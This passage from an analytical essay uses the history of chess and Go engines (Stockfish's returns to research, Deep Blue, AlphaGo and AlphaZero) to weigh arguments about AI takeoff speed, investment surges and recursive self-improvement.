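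So the estimates are a better guide to the general size of the effect than to what would have happened in 1975. It seems plausible that ten times the effort would make progress two to six times faster at first, with a smaller speedup after a few years. That would have considerably shortened the climb from beginner to champion, but it would not have compressed forty years into one or two unless λ was far higher than anything measured for Stockfish.

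### How later work on AI uses r

The same ratio has become central to a debate about whether AI could speed up its own development. Suppose AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Doubling their software efficiency would double the number of AI researchers that the hardware could run, so effort would rise in proportion to A. Replacing I with A in the law gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

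Growth speeds up over time if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and slows down if r is below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take two months, three months, and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second and third doublings instead take three papers and four and a half, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last, and efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop its growth earlier.

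With the Stockfish exponents, each doubling would take about 6 percent longer than the one before, so progress would fizzle, but slowly. If the first doubling took a month, nine would fit into the first year, for a gain of more than 500-fold. Progress could therefore be very fast for a time even with r just under 1, though it could not accelerate forever.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. For each, they had only a single average rate of improvement, which they combined with counts of people publishing in the field and weak starting assumptions about the exponents.

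| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

*The range for Stockfish is a rough calculation from its standard error. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with many linear constraints. SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true.*

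Chess has the lowest estimate and the best data, and analysts disagree about how much weight to give it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes these results, gives chess the most weight because of its data. It concludes that if AI research resembles work on chess engines, the estimate is weak evidence against a runaway acceleration. Forethought gives more weight to computer vision, which is closer to the methods behind current AI. It also raises its estimate to allow for gains that efficiency figures miss, such as new abilities, and its best guess is between 1 and 4.

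Other researchers have used the results as inputs to larger models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes returns of about 1.25 for software and cites computer vision and chess as examples. This is about 50% higher than the chess estimate, which is below 1, although the model allows for roughly a tenfold range of uncertainty.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues set out what they would need to know to tell whether AI progress has begun to accelerate on its own. They roughly calculate that for it to do so, each one-point rise in a general index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the recent effect at around 9 percent and think it is increasing. They propose measuring the return to research, r, by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of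 effort. They derive this method for a field in balanced growth, and AI may be no closer to balanced growth than Stockfish was. For Stockfish, the same division overstated r almost threefold.

Computing power complicates these forecasts, much as it does the history of chess. Forethought lowers its best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays constant, because past improvements in AI software came while researchers had ever more computing for experiments. Epoch AI gives the same reason for caution. More efficient software would partly make up for the lack of hardware growth, since researchers could run more experiments on the same machines. A chess engine that needs half the computing can play twice as many test games at its old strength, but its developers want to know whether a change helps at full strength, and those games take as long as before.

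## Episodes in which effort jumped

Stockfish's testing effort changed gradually, by about a quarter a year. But a few times in the history of game programs, a large company brought in far more money or computing power than anyone had used before. These episodes are rough natural experiments, because if progress depends on effort, it should have sped up when the company arrived. IBM backed a chess machine from 1989 to 1997. DeepMind, which Google owns, turned to Go in the mid-2010s and to chess in 2017.

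### Deep Thought and Deep Blue

Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, was a side project. Murray Campbell, one of the graduate students who built it, told Scientific American that he was working on artificial intelligence more generally at the time. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu started on the hardware in 1985 and spent about six months designing its central chip, which generated the possible moves. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play.

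IBM hired Hsu, Campbell and a third member of the team in 1989 and 1990. Joseph Hoane soon replaced the third, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), so the core of the project was still three people. The team had grown a little by the 1997 match. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) lists five members and reports that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on testing and chess knowledge since August 1996. Three more grandmasters helped prepare the openings.

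The number of people therefore hardly rose from the five students of 1988, though IBM paid its team to do full-time what the students had done alongside their degrees. If the students spent half their time on the project, effort rose from 2.5 full-time equivalents to about three in the early 1990s and at least six in the final year, a much smaller increase than in computing power.

| Year | Machine | Chess processors | Positions per second | Rating relative to Kasparov |
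|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Deep Thought | 2 | 0.7 million | −350 |
| 1995 | Deep Thought 2 | 14 | 3–5 million | −200 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue, first version | 216 | 50–100 million | −120 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, second version | 480 | 126 million | +60 |

*The ratings for 1989 and 1995 are the team's own estimates. Those for 1996 and 1997 follow from the scores of the two matches, 2–4 and 3½–2½.*

The machine gained about 410 points on Kasparov in just under eight years, or a little over 50 a year. Ordinary engines were improving at the same pace. IBM's support seems to have preserved the students' existing lead without speeding up progress over the whole period.

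The gain was also very uneven. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) put Deep Thought 2 only 200 points behind Kasparov, which implies a gain of about 25 points a year since 1989, half the usual rate. The best programs for personal computers were catching up. At the 1995 world computer championship, IBM's entry drew with one such program, WChess, and lost to another, Fritz, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. Two games prove little, but they do show that after six years of corporate funding the machine could lose to a program that anyone could buy.

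The machine's rating then rose about 260 points in two years. The gain came late mainly because the new chip took more than three years to design. It was a complete chess machine with over a million transistors, compared with about 36,000 in the old chip. Hsu worked on it while Campbell and Hoane improved the interim machine. The first chips arrived in September 1995 with faults, and the corrected ones came in January 1996, a month before the first match against Kasparov. Work of this kind raises the rating all at once, when it is finished, so the ratings of the early 1990s are a poor measure of how much the team was getting done.

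### Computing power and chess knowledge in Deep Blue

Between 1989 and 1997 the machine became about 180 times as fast, or seven and a half doublings. By the common rule of thumb of 60 points a doubling, the extra speed alone would add 450 points, slightly more than the machine gained. Ordinary engines kept pace with much less growth in computing, because about half of their progress came from better software. On these rough figures, IBM paid for hardware to make gains that other programmers made partly by writing better programs.

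The two matches against Kasparov suggest a larger role for chess knowledge. Speed roughly doubled between them, which should have added about 60 points, but the result improved by 180. Campbell and colleagues had decided the machine's search was good enough, so they spent nearly all their time on the evaluation function, which scores positions. They increased the number of features it recognised from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Benjamin's test games had exposed some of the weaknesses they were trying to correct.

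Six games are too few to settle this, however, because the margin of error on the 1997 result is about 200 points either way. Kasparov's own mistakes also contributed to the result. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and lost the sixth after making a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move.

A hardware fault in early 1997 allowed a better comparison by slowing a single chip to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed. At that speed, the chip examined about as many positions per second as the fastest commercial program on a good personal computer. Hsu reports that it still won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs. He concluded that the chip was probably at least 200 rating points stronger, even at the same speed.

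But the chip did far more computing than its opponents on the same number of positions. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the chip's work on each position. Even the slowed chip did the equivalent of 7 to 14 billion instructions a second, well over ten times what its opponents' computer could do. The chip's better chess knowledge depended on this extra computing, because checking so many features would have made a program on an ordinary computer too slow.

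The chips scored 95 percent against commercial programs over 40 games, some played by a small 24-chip version of Deep Blue. Hsu converts this to a lead of 300 to 500 rating points, or six to ten years of ordinary progress. He warns that the result has no bearing on real playing strength, because his machines kept exploiting the same weaknesses in their opponents. The estimate is still consistent with the later record, since software on ordinary computers passed Kasparov's best rating nine years after the match.

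### IBM's spending

Deep Blue is usually said to have cost IBM about $5 million. The figure appears in *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007), a newspaper article that gives no source for it and doesn't explain whether it covers salaries, hardware or prizes. As a rough check, three people working for seven years, with a few more near the end, make about 25 person-years, which might have cost $1.5 million to $3 million at the time. The prize funds of the two matches were $500,000 and $1.1 million. If IBM paid both, the total is $3.1 million to $4.6 million before the cost of any chips or computers. So $5 million is plausible if IBM lent the project a supercomputer for free, and probably too low otherwise.

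IBM's project cost about $8 million in 2020 dollars, or $1 million a year over eight years. The rest of computer chess cost between $2 million and $26 million in 1995. IBM's project was very expensive for a single team, but it may have added as little as 4 percent to the field's total spending, and probably added no more than 50 percent.

IBM also said that the 1996 match had brought it more than $250 million worth of free advertising. That figure is the company's valuation of its own publicity, not the project's budget. Even if it was ten times too high, the project had already earned back its cost several times over. The publicity motive would also explain why the effort ended so abruptly. According to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, IBM retired Deep Blue only months after the rematch, when there was little more publicity to gain by beating Kasparov again.

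The team could have used more money and people. IBM had sold at least one supercomputer of the same type with more than 4,000 processors, and Hsu thought that anyone willing to pay could build a chess machine over a hundred times faster without improving the chips. Campbell and colleagues list work they left unfinished, such as making the processors work together more efficiently, tuning the evaluation much further and adding methods for skipping unpromising lines. They also ran out of time to use the chip's connection for extra circuits. This is good evidence that a larger team would have built a stronger machine by 1997, though it doesn't show how much stronger.

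### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the games and 64 of a newer type to train the neural network. Training took about nine hours. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest. That is a score of 64 percent, equivalent to a lead of 100 rating points.

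Critics objected to the conditions. Each side had one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions. It was also a year-old version, with no library of openings and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. DeepMind answered most of these complaints in a fuller report in 2018. In a new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six, which gives a lead of about 50 rating points.

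The two programs still ran on different kinds of processor, and there is no agreed way to divide hardware fairly between them. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody else could repeat the match. But volunteers used its published method to build an open engine, Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the final of a leading engine championship in 2019. The method was clearly competitive with the best conventional engine, whatever the exact margin.

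Assuming progress of fifty rating points a year, AlphaZero was one or two years ahead of an engine that volunteers had been improving with their network of test computers. This probably understates its lead, because frequent draws compress rating gaps at this level. Even so, the lead was much smaller than one might expect from the computing used to train it.

The effort that went into AlphaZero is harder to measure. The first report had thirteen authors, but the same program also learned Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. In a published 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky observed that DeepMind was aiming at generality rather than raw strength and wanted to play chess with simpler code that could do more things. The work specific to chess may have been very small, while the neural network research behind AlphaZero was far larger than anything in the history of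 computer chess. AlphaZero therefore reflects a surge in computing and borrowed ideas more than a surge in chess programming.

### What the Swedish list could register

Deep Blue and AlphaZero could not have appeared on the SSDF list because neither ran on standard hardware. Deep Blue depended on 480 special chips, and its two versions together played only twelve games under tournament conditions at full size, too few for a reliable rating. AlphaZero needed Google's processors and was never on sale. So the data in which AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018 left out the two best-known surges.

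If Deep Blue had been eligible, its lead of 300 to 500 points would have been by far the largest jump on the list, equal to six to ten years of progress, compared with four years for the 2008 jump. It might just have reached AI Impacts' threshold. But a list that included special machines would also have included Deep Thought from 1988, which was already far ahead of the microcomputers, so Deep Blue's jump in 1997 would have been smaller. AlphaZero's lead of one or two years would hardly have stood out.

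The list can show a sudden improvement in commercial software, as it did in 2008. The new test computers explain only part of that jump, because Grace points out that two other lists also jumped then without changing their hardware. Rybka's improvement was therefore real, and it was mainly the work of one programmer, Vasik Rajlich, not the result of any known surge in investment.

Longer charts that mix several sources have a different problem. One that Grace reprints uses special machines such as Deep Thought and Deep Blue up to 1997 and programs from the Swedish list afterwards. It switches from the best machine of any kind to the best software for ordinary computers just as IBM's effort ended, so it is a poor guide to how long the effects of a surge last.

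AlphaZero's ideas eventually reached ordinary engines in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. Christiano thought the latest rating on the Swedish list in 2021 reflected only an early version of such networks, and he wanted at least one more data point before judging their effect. The smooth Swedish record therefore mostly reflects small teams improving consumer products, with outside breakthroughs arriving late and indirectly, so it arguably doesn't test what happens when investment surges. Deep Blue's ratings are a better test, and over eight years they rose no faster than other programs' ratings.

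### Go before and after DeepMind

Go players make unequal games fairer by letting the weaker player place extra stones on the board at the start. One stone corresponds to about one amateur grade. Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though less steadily than chess programs. Until 2000, the program that won a tournament called the Ing Cup could challenge strong young human players, with a handicap in the program's favor. The smallest handicap at which a program had won dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another time it didn't change for three years. Later ratings from a public Go server, which are more reliable, show the leading program, Zen, gaining close to a grade a year between 2009 and 2013.

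Grace's few lines on effort name nine Go programs by individuals or pairs and five by university groups, but give no hours or budgets. If each university group had three to five members and everyone spent a quarter to half of their time on Go, the 14 programs took the equivalent of roughly 6 to 20 people working full time. This estimate is low because it leaves out other programs.

Christiano said Go had received "much less development effort" than chess. The figures don't clearly support this for the years just before DeepMind began working on Go. The estimate for chess in the 2000s is 7 to 150 full-time equivalents, so the two fields might have been about the same size. The higher estimates for chess rely on guesses about engines that never entered tournaments. Christiano is probably right about the total over several decades, because chess had far more programmers in the 1970s and 1980s.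 He is also right that nobody had attempted Go with anything like DeepMind's resources before. Twenty people signed the company's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, and Christiano thought even this early version had taken much more engineering than any earlier Go program.

One of the main subjects of the 2021 discussion was how far ahead of the trend this put DeepMind. Christiano first argued that AlphaGo had barely beaten the trend. By his account, the best programs of 2012 played at the level of a good amateur, four or five grades above the bottom of the expert scale. The version of AlphaGo DeepMind first described, about four years later, was four or five stones better, and one of those stones came from using more computing during the game. The trend of a stone a year already predicted a gain of four. Beating the world's best players took another stone or two, which DeepMind could get by adding more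 computing.

But AlphaGo kept improving. Christiano estimated that a later version was another eight stones stronger. He called it AlphaZero, but the paper he cited describes AlphaGo Zero. He put DeepMind seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, attributed about three of those stones to computing, and settled on a lead of five or six years.

Within three hours he had raised this estimate to ten years. DeepMind's ratings put the later version about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. Programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for more powerful hardware during play and something more because self-play tends to exaggerate differences, which left seven to nine years. His best guess overall was ten, which he admitted was "a lot bigger than 5".

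Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress. He asked how the chess record would look if measured in pawn handicaps, and suspected that someone had searched past data for a measure that made the outcome look predictable. He considered going from a good amateur to a top professional in four years an enormous leap. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 had been that strong, except perhaps in fast games or other narrow conditions.

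Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, about 230, and that the trend line predated AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the clarification. Grace's survey had reported one stone a year in 2013, which supports Christiano's claim that the trend came first. Christiano's final estimate was also in Elo, so the choice of unit no longer mattered. But he did not address the doubt about whether the programs of 2012 were as strong as their ratings suggested. If they were weaker, AlphaGo's early progress was faster than he estimated.

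### New methods, able people and good timing

Christiano's estimate gives a rough measure of how much the extra effort sped up progress. Being ten years ahead after five years means that Go made 15 years' worth of progress in that time, three times the earlier rate. If effort on Go rose tenfold, this is close to the 2.5-fold speedup expected from the Stockfish estimates. If effort only tripled, progress rose in proportion to it, which would be a much higher return. Either is possible, because the number of people working on Go before and after is so uncertain.

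Both readings attribute the effect of a new method to effort. The writer Gwern, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, argued that it is misleading to call AlphaGo a continuation of the old trend. The earlier programs chose moves by playing out large numbers of random games, and he says progress with this approach had stagnated. Even in 2021, programs that used it without neural networks were still far weaker than human champions. The ratings up to 2013 don't show stagnation, so if he is right, it is mainly about later years. But if the old methods were close to their limit, hiring ten times as many people to refine them might have achieved very little.

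The new method also came from outside Go. Grace quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun on a 2012 image-recognition competition in which a neural network had an error rate of 15 percent, while everyone else was at 25. AlphaGo used the same general type of network to judge positions and suggest moves. A count of people working on Go would leave out everyone who had developed this type of network.

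Each company also recruited unusually able people. IBM hired the team that had already built the world's strongest chess machine. DeepMind's team included Aja Huang, who had written a tournament-winning Go program as a student. If a company hires the best people in a field and then advances faster than the field, some of the difference comes from talent. A company that hired the next-best hundred programmers would probably have got less from each of them.

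Companies also choose when to invest. When IBM took over Deep Thought, Hsu and its other designers already had a fairly good idea of what they needed to build. Extrapolating from Deep Thought's rating, they calculated that to close the gap with Kasparov and allow for his preparation, the new machine would have to look three moves deeper (counting each side's moves separately), which meant examining at least 150 million positions a second. Deep Blue averaged 126 million in the match it won. In 1999 Hsu named shogi as a good next target for the same skills and said that Go might still be "well beyond a computer's reach". IBM did not attempt Go, but DeepMind did fifteen years later, when neural networks had just become good at recognising patterns.

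It is hard to tell whether surges in effort cause fast progress or whether people invest more when fast progress has become possible. The best test would be a surge directed at a problem regardless of whether it was ready to be solved. The Ing Cup comes closest. It offered larger prizes for Go programs that could win with smaller handicaps, when no good method existed, and progress remained slightly below one stone a year. This is weak evidence, because it is unknown how much extra work the prizes attracted. Failed efforts also attract far less attention than Deep Blue or AlphaGo, so a list of famous surges will make effort look more productive than it is.

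These episodes support a modest version of the premise that progress depends on effort. DeepMind's investment probably brought forward several years of progress in Go, and IBM could have built a better machine with more people. In chess, however, eight years of IBM's funding produced the usual fifty points a year, and AlphaZero's advantage was equivalent to a year or two of progress. Of the three episodes, only Go looks like a sharp break from the trend, and it also owed the most to a discovery in another field.

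## Whether the lesson carries over to fields with surging investment

Effort on Go multiplied once, when DeepMind started working on it. Effort on AI as a whole has multiplied nearly every year for more than a decade, so predicting AI progress from chess means applying a result from a field whose inputs grew slowly to one whose inputs are growing very fast.

### How different the inputs are

The gap is easiest to see in computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The computing used by leading chess programs grew 38 percent a year. At the AI rate, the hundred-million-fold growth that took chess 62 years would take twelve or thirteen. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the chess figure covers computing used during play and the AI figure covers computing used in training.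 The world's stock of AI chips is growing a little more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electricity capacity that the company uses the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that many companies use to train AI. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million at the end of 2025. If an H100's worth of computing costs $20,000 and lasts five years, OpenAI's chips cost about $7 billion a year. If half of that is for research and the rest is for serving customers, the research chips alone cost 100 to 1,400 times as much per year as all of computer chess did in 1995, before counting buildings, electricity or salaries. Anthropic's spending on computing is also growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

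Staff numbers have grown more slowly, though still much faster than in chess. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Many of these employees don't do research. Epoch AI found that sales was the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If between a quarter and half of the 4,500 worked on research, OpenAI had 10 to 130 times as many people improving its models as all of computer chess had in 1995.

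| Input | Yearly growth in chess | Yearly growth in AI | OpenAI compared with all of chess in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 5% from the 1970s to the 1990s, little after 1985 | 100–200% | 10–130 times |
| Spending | about 3% from 1975 to 1995 | about 300% | 100–1,400 times |
| Computing | 38% | 300–400% | – |

*The growth in AI spending is for Anthropic's computing only. The spending ratio counts only research chips.*

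The ratios in the last column depend on guesses about what share of each company does research, but no plausible correction to those guesses would eliminate the gap. The premise that effort in AI is large and rising fast therefore holds.

Revenue has grown even faster than these inputs. Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August, a fiftyfold rise in under three years. The chess-computer industry also had a boom, but its customers could hardly tell a strong program from a weak one, so manufacturers had little reason to spend their revenue on programmers. AI customers pay for ability, so a better model brings in money for more computing, which improves the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their models, but note that investors, not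 customers, still finance most of the companies' spending. Computer chess never had such a loop, which is probably the main reason the effort put into it stayed small.

### What a surge does to speed

The objection is strongest when people use chess to predict how long progress in AI will take, rather than how smooth it will be. For a rough calculation, suppose that research effort in computer chess had tripled every year and its computing had grown 4.5-fold, as in AI. With the returns to effort that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, about 0.83, software efficiency would have grown 2.5-fold a year. Software and hardware together would have doubled effective computing power about three and a half times a year. If each doubling is worth 40 to 60 rating points, engines would have gained 140 to 210 points a year instead of about 43, and they would have gone from beginner level to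 beyond Kasparov in ten to fifteen years rather than 49.

This calculation applies an estimate from modern test games to a period when programmers worked quite differently, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But it gives an idea of how strong the objection is. Using the 49 years from the chess record as a forecast for AI would be a serious mistake, but it is safer to infer only that the crossing takes years rather than days. To cover the same 2,100 points in a single year, software efficiency and computing would have had to double 35 times between them, a more than thirty-billion-fold improvement that far exceeds any surge in investment.

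The surge can't go on indefinitely either. If the two companies' $105 billion in revenue tripled every year for another five years, it would reach about $25 trillion, not far below US annual GDP. Growth would have to slow long before then, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster. Local opposition could slow it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. So a forecast that extends current input growth for decades would be as careless as one that assumes progress will be as gradual as it was in chess.

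### Why Christiano expects large fields to be smooth

Christiano expects gradual progress in AI mainly because the field is becoming crowded, with many well-funded groups already competing, so that somebody has already made most of the easy improvements. The gradual progress in chess is not his main reason.

In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he described AlphaGo as what happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the standard. The laboratory finds many improvements that nobody had the resources to make. Once an industry has spent heavily for years, a newcomer finds far fewer. New ideas still arrive, but each is small compared with everything the industry already does, and several competitors are usually close behind. He expects AI to resemble semiconductors, aircraft, solar panels and most other technologies in this respect, and considers nuclear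 weapons the most extreme plausible case. Even there, he pointed out, the United States accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of the American total.

At the time, he put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions. He also said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion to a trillion in a single year. His argument therefore requires spending to be high before the critical period and not to leap during it. Recent figures are uncomfortably close to that exception. Epoch AI's revenue data for 2026 imply growth of 7.5-fold a year. The fourfold growth in Anthropic's computing bill is probably a better comparison, because revenue is not research spending, but a field growing this fast has had little time to use up the opportunities that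 each new level of spending creates.

If Christiano is right that crowded fields progress more smoothly, the neglect that objectors point to makes computer chess's smooth record more impressive. How much more depends on what "neglected" means. Computer chess had little money but many competitors. By the mid-1990s about thirty programs entered the largest championships, and for much of the field's history programmers exchanged ideas freely, so an easy improvement was unlikely to go unnoticed for long. What matters to Christiano is whether easy gains remain, and by that test computer chess may have been fairly crowded for its size. If so, its smooth record is roughly what his theory predicts and gives gradualism only a little extra support.

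Go programs also improved fairly steadily while the field was small, then jumped when an organization far larger than any already in the field joined it. A mismatch in size between a newcomer and the existing field seems to matter more for jumps than the size of the field itself. Few organizations could now create such a mismatch in AI. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing, and Epoch AI doubts that their leading AI laboratories use even half of it. If one of these laboratories now has between a third and half of its parent company's chips and suddenly received the rest, its computing would double or triple. That would give it a large advantage over its competitors, but it would be a much smaller change than DeepMind's arrival in a field of a few part-time Go programmers.

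### Can anyone find a smooth graph?

Yudkowsky replies that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries and performance measures that produce them. He trusts the size of the world economy more than most such measures because it seems an obvious choice rather than a handpicked one. But it is smooth because it adds up a huge number of things, and he thinks a powerful AI would hardly show up in it until very late for the same reason. Christiano answers that he has looked at every example he could find, and asks for cases other than nuclear weapons in which a technology had the sort of sudden impact Yudkowsky expects.

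This objection has limited force against the choice of Elo ratings as a measure, because chess players used them for their own purposes long before anyone argued about takeoff. The choice of field is more open to suspicion. Chess has a long rating list because thousands of people enjoy making engines play each other, and abilities that nobody measured every year can't appear in a collection of smooth trends. If abilities that improve suddenly are also less likely to be measured every year, the collection will make progress look more regular than it was.

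A measure can also rise smoothly while what matters changes abruptly. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom sets off others. The reaction dies out if each sets off an average of 0.999 more, but grows without help at 1.001, even though the difference in design is tiny. The change is milder in chess, where a machine rated 200 points below the world champion would almost never win a six-game match and one rated 200 points above him would almost always win. Machines that gain 50 points a year take eight years to cross that range, while machines that gain 200 take two. The rating rises steadily in both cases, but at the faster rate the people affected have a quarter of the time to adjust.

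Speed and smoothness are separate questions about the chess record, but in practice both affect how much warning people get. Gradualists value smooth progress partly because it gives warning. If a surge in investment makes progress four times as fast, the curve may still be smooth but give much less warning than one would expect from the chess record.

### Where the crowded field ends

In another reply, a commenter on the published discussion argued that Christiano's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. Powered flight was uncrowded when the Wright brothers took it up, but flight in general was already crowded with work on balloons and airships. Similarly, if a small group builds a transformative AI with some new "Technology X", people could say afterwards that Technology X was uncrowded even though AI was crowded, so no jump would count as evidence against the theory.

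Whether AlphaZero counts against Christiano depends on how one defines its field. In 2017, chess programming had well-established competitors and machine learning was one of the busiest fields in computer science, but very few people were working on chess engines that learned to judge positions from self-play. One can therefore describe AlphaZero as a jump in a crowded field or as the first serious effort in a nearly empty one.

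Other people in the thread suggested that the boundary problem is less damaging than it looks. They argued that progress is jumpy in a narrow field but the jumps average out in a broad one, so the theory can make a sensible prediction at each scale. The original commenter accepted this but added that some narrow fields matter far more than others. The Manhattan Project might be a small step in military technology when averaged over every kind of weapon, but it had an unusually large effect.

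Christiano's answer was that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and improves faster. In important areas, people notice and invest before the new technology overtakes the old one, so outsiders can see it coming. When a technology does seem to appear suddenly, he thinks the usual reason is that a large private project kept quiet about its early versions. AlphaZero fits this explanation well, because DeepMind could watch its program improve from random play, while everyone else first heard of it after it had beaten Stockfish. But if the developers of a powerful AI kept equally quiet, progress that looked continuous to them would still surprise the rest of the world.

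In November 2021 the two men applied the theory to a new case. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from far less practice than its predecessors. Gwern estimated that a comparable version of MuZero, DeepMind's earlier program, would have needed about four times as much practice as EfficientZero. Yudkowsky thought this might refute Christiano's view, because it was a big jump in an area he considered central to AI. Christiano replied that people had studied this benchmark for only about two years, that progress on it had been rapid throughout, and that DeepMind had apparently not designed MuZero for it. Yudkowsky answered that the last step to a dangerous AI might also happen in an area that people had neglected for two years.

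Christiano did at least commit himself to a number. If DeepMind had put as much work into the problem after MuZero as the new project did, and had failed, he would have given the new project only a 10 to 20 percent chance of such a large improvement. This is the right way to keep the theory testable. One has to measure how much effort a field receives before seeing whether it jumps, which requires the kind of headcount that hardly anyone makes. (He isn't certain of gradual progress in any case. In the same comment thread he gave about a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff, by which he meant that the world economy would double in one year without first having doubled over four.)

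Christiano says that having many researchers makes progress smooth, and the commenter's best reply may be that the cause could run the other way. Fields where many small improvements are possible may attract more people, because ordinary researchers can contribute and get paid for it, while a field that depends on a few great insights would employ fewer. If so, the number of people in AI is good evidence about the kind of progress available today but weak evidence that the pace won't change abruptly. Chess fits this explanation too, because its programs were so easy to change and test that small improvements were plentiful, however many programmers there were.

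### When investment in AI did surge

AI has had several years of surging investment, so we can check how fast it has progressed. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single scale. The best models' scores rise in a roughly straight line, much as chess engines' Elo ratings do. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about eight points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, which runs to September 2026, puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

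The pace of AI progress increased once and then stayed about the same. This looks more like gradual progress than a runaway process, but it also shows that the pace can nearly double within a short time, which the steady chess ratings gave no reason to expect.

It is much harder to say whether money caused the change. Investment had been growing for years before April 2024, and the computing used for training had grown four- to fivefold annually since 2010, so there is no period without growth to compare with the surge. Under the law that Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish, the pace of progress can double permanently only if the growth rate of effort doubles. The training figures show no such change, although Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on training since 2024 are scarce.

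The methods changed at about the same time. In late 2024 the leading companies began releasing reasoning models, which they train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. They may have found this method because they were spending so much on experiments, or it may have been due to be discovered anyway and would have worked on a smaller budget. The same uncertainty applies to AlphaGo, and the index can't show which explanation is right in either case.

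After the bend, the index did not speed up again, even though combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew about threefold in 2024, nearly fivefold in 2025 and at a rate of 7.5-fold a year in the first part of 2026. This may be partly because companies need time to turn revenue into data centres and data centres into models. But these figures do not support the idea that each increase in the growth of investment quickly produces a matching increase in the pace of AI.

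The recent pace is close to what one would expect from the inputs alone. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, a tenfold increase in training computing goes with about 15 more points on the index, so computing that grows 4.5-fold a year should add about ten points a year. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, as one of their sources estimates, that should add another seven. The total of 17 is slightly more than the 14 or 15 observed. Computing accounts for a little over half of that total, about the same share that Grace attributed to hardware in chess. The calculation doesn't explain why progress was so much slower before 2024, when computing was growing just as fast.

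### Whether AI research has begun to drive itself

Unlike chess engines, AI systems now help to build their successors. If this help became strong enough, past records of human effort would be of little use for predicting the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues call AI progress self-sustaining when it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers, the amount of computing and other outside inputs stopped growing.

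In their simplest calculation, this depends on multiplying three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency corresponds to about 6.5 points. Each additional point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, which gives their threshold of about 15 percent.

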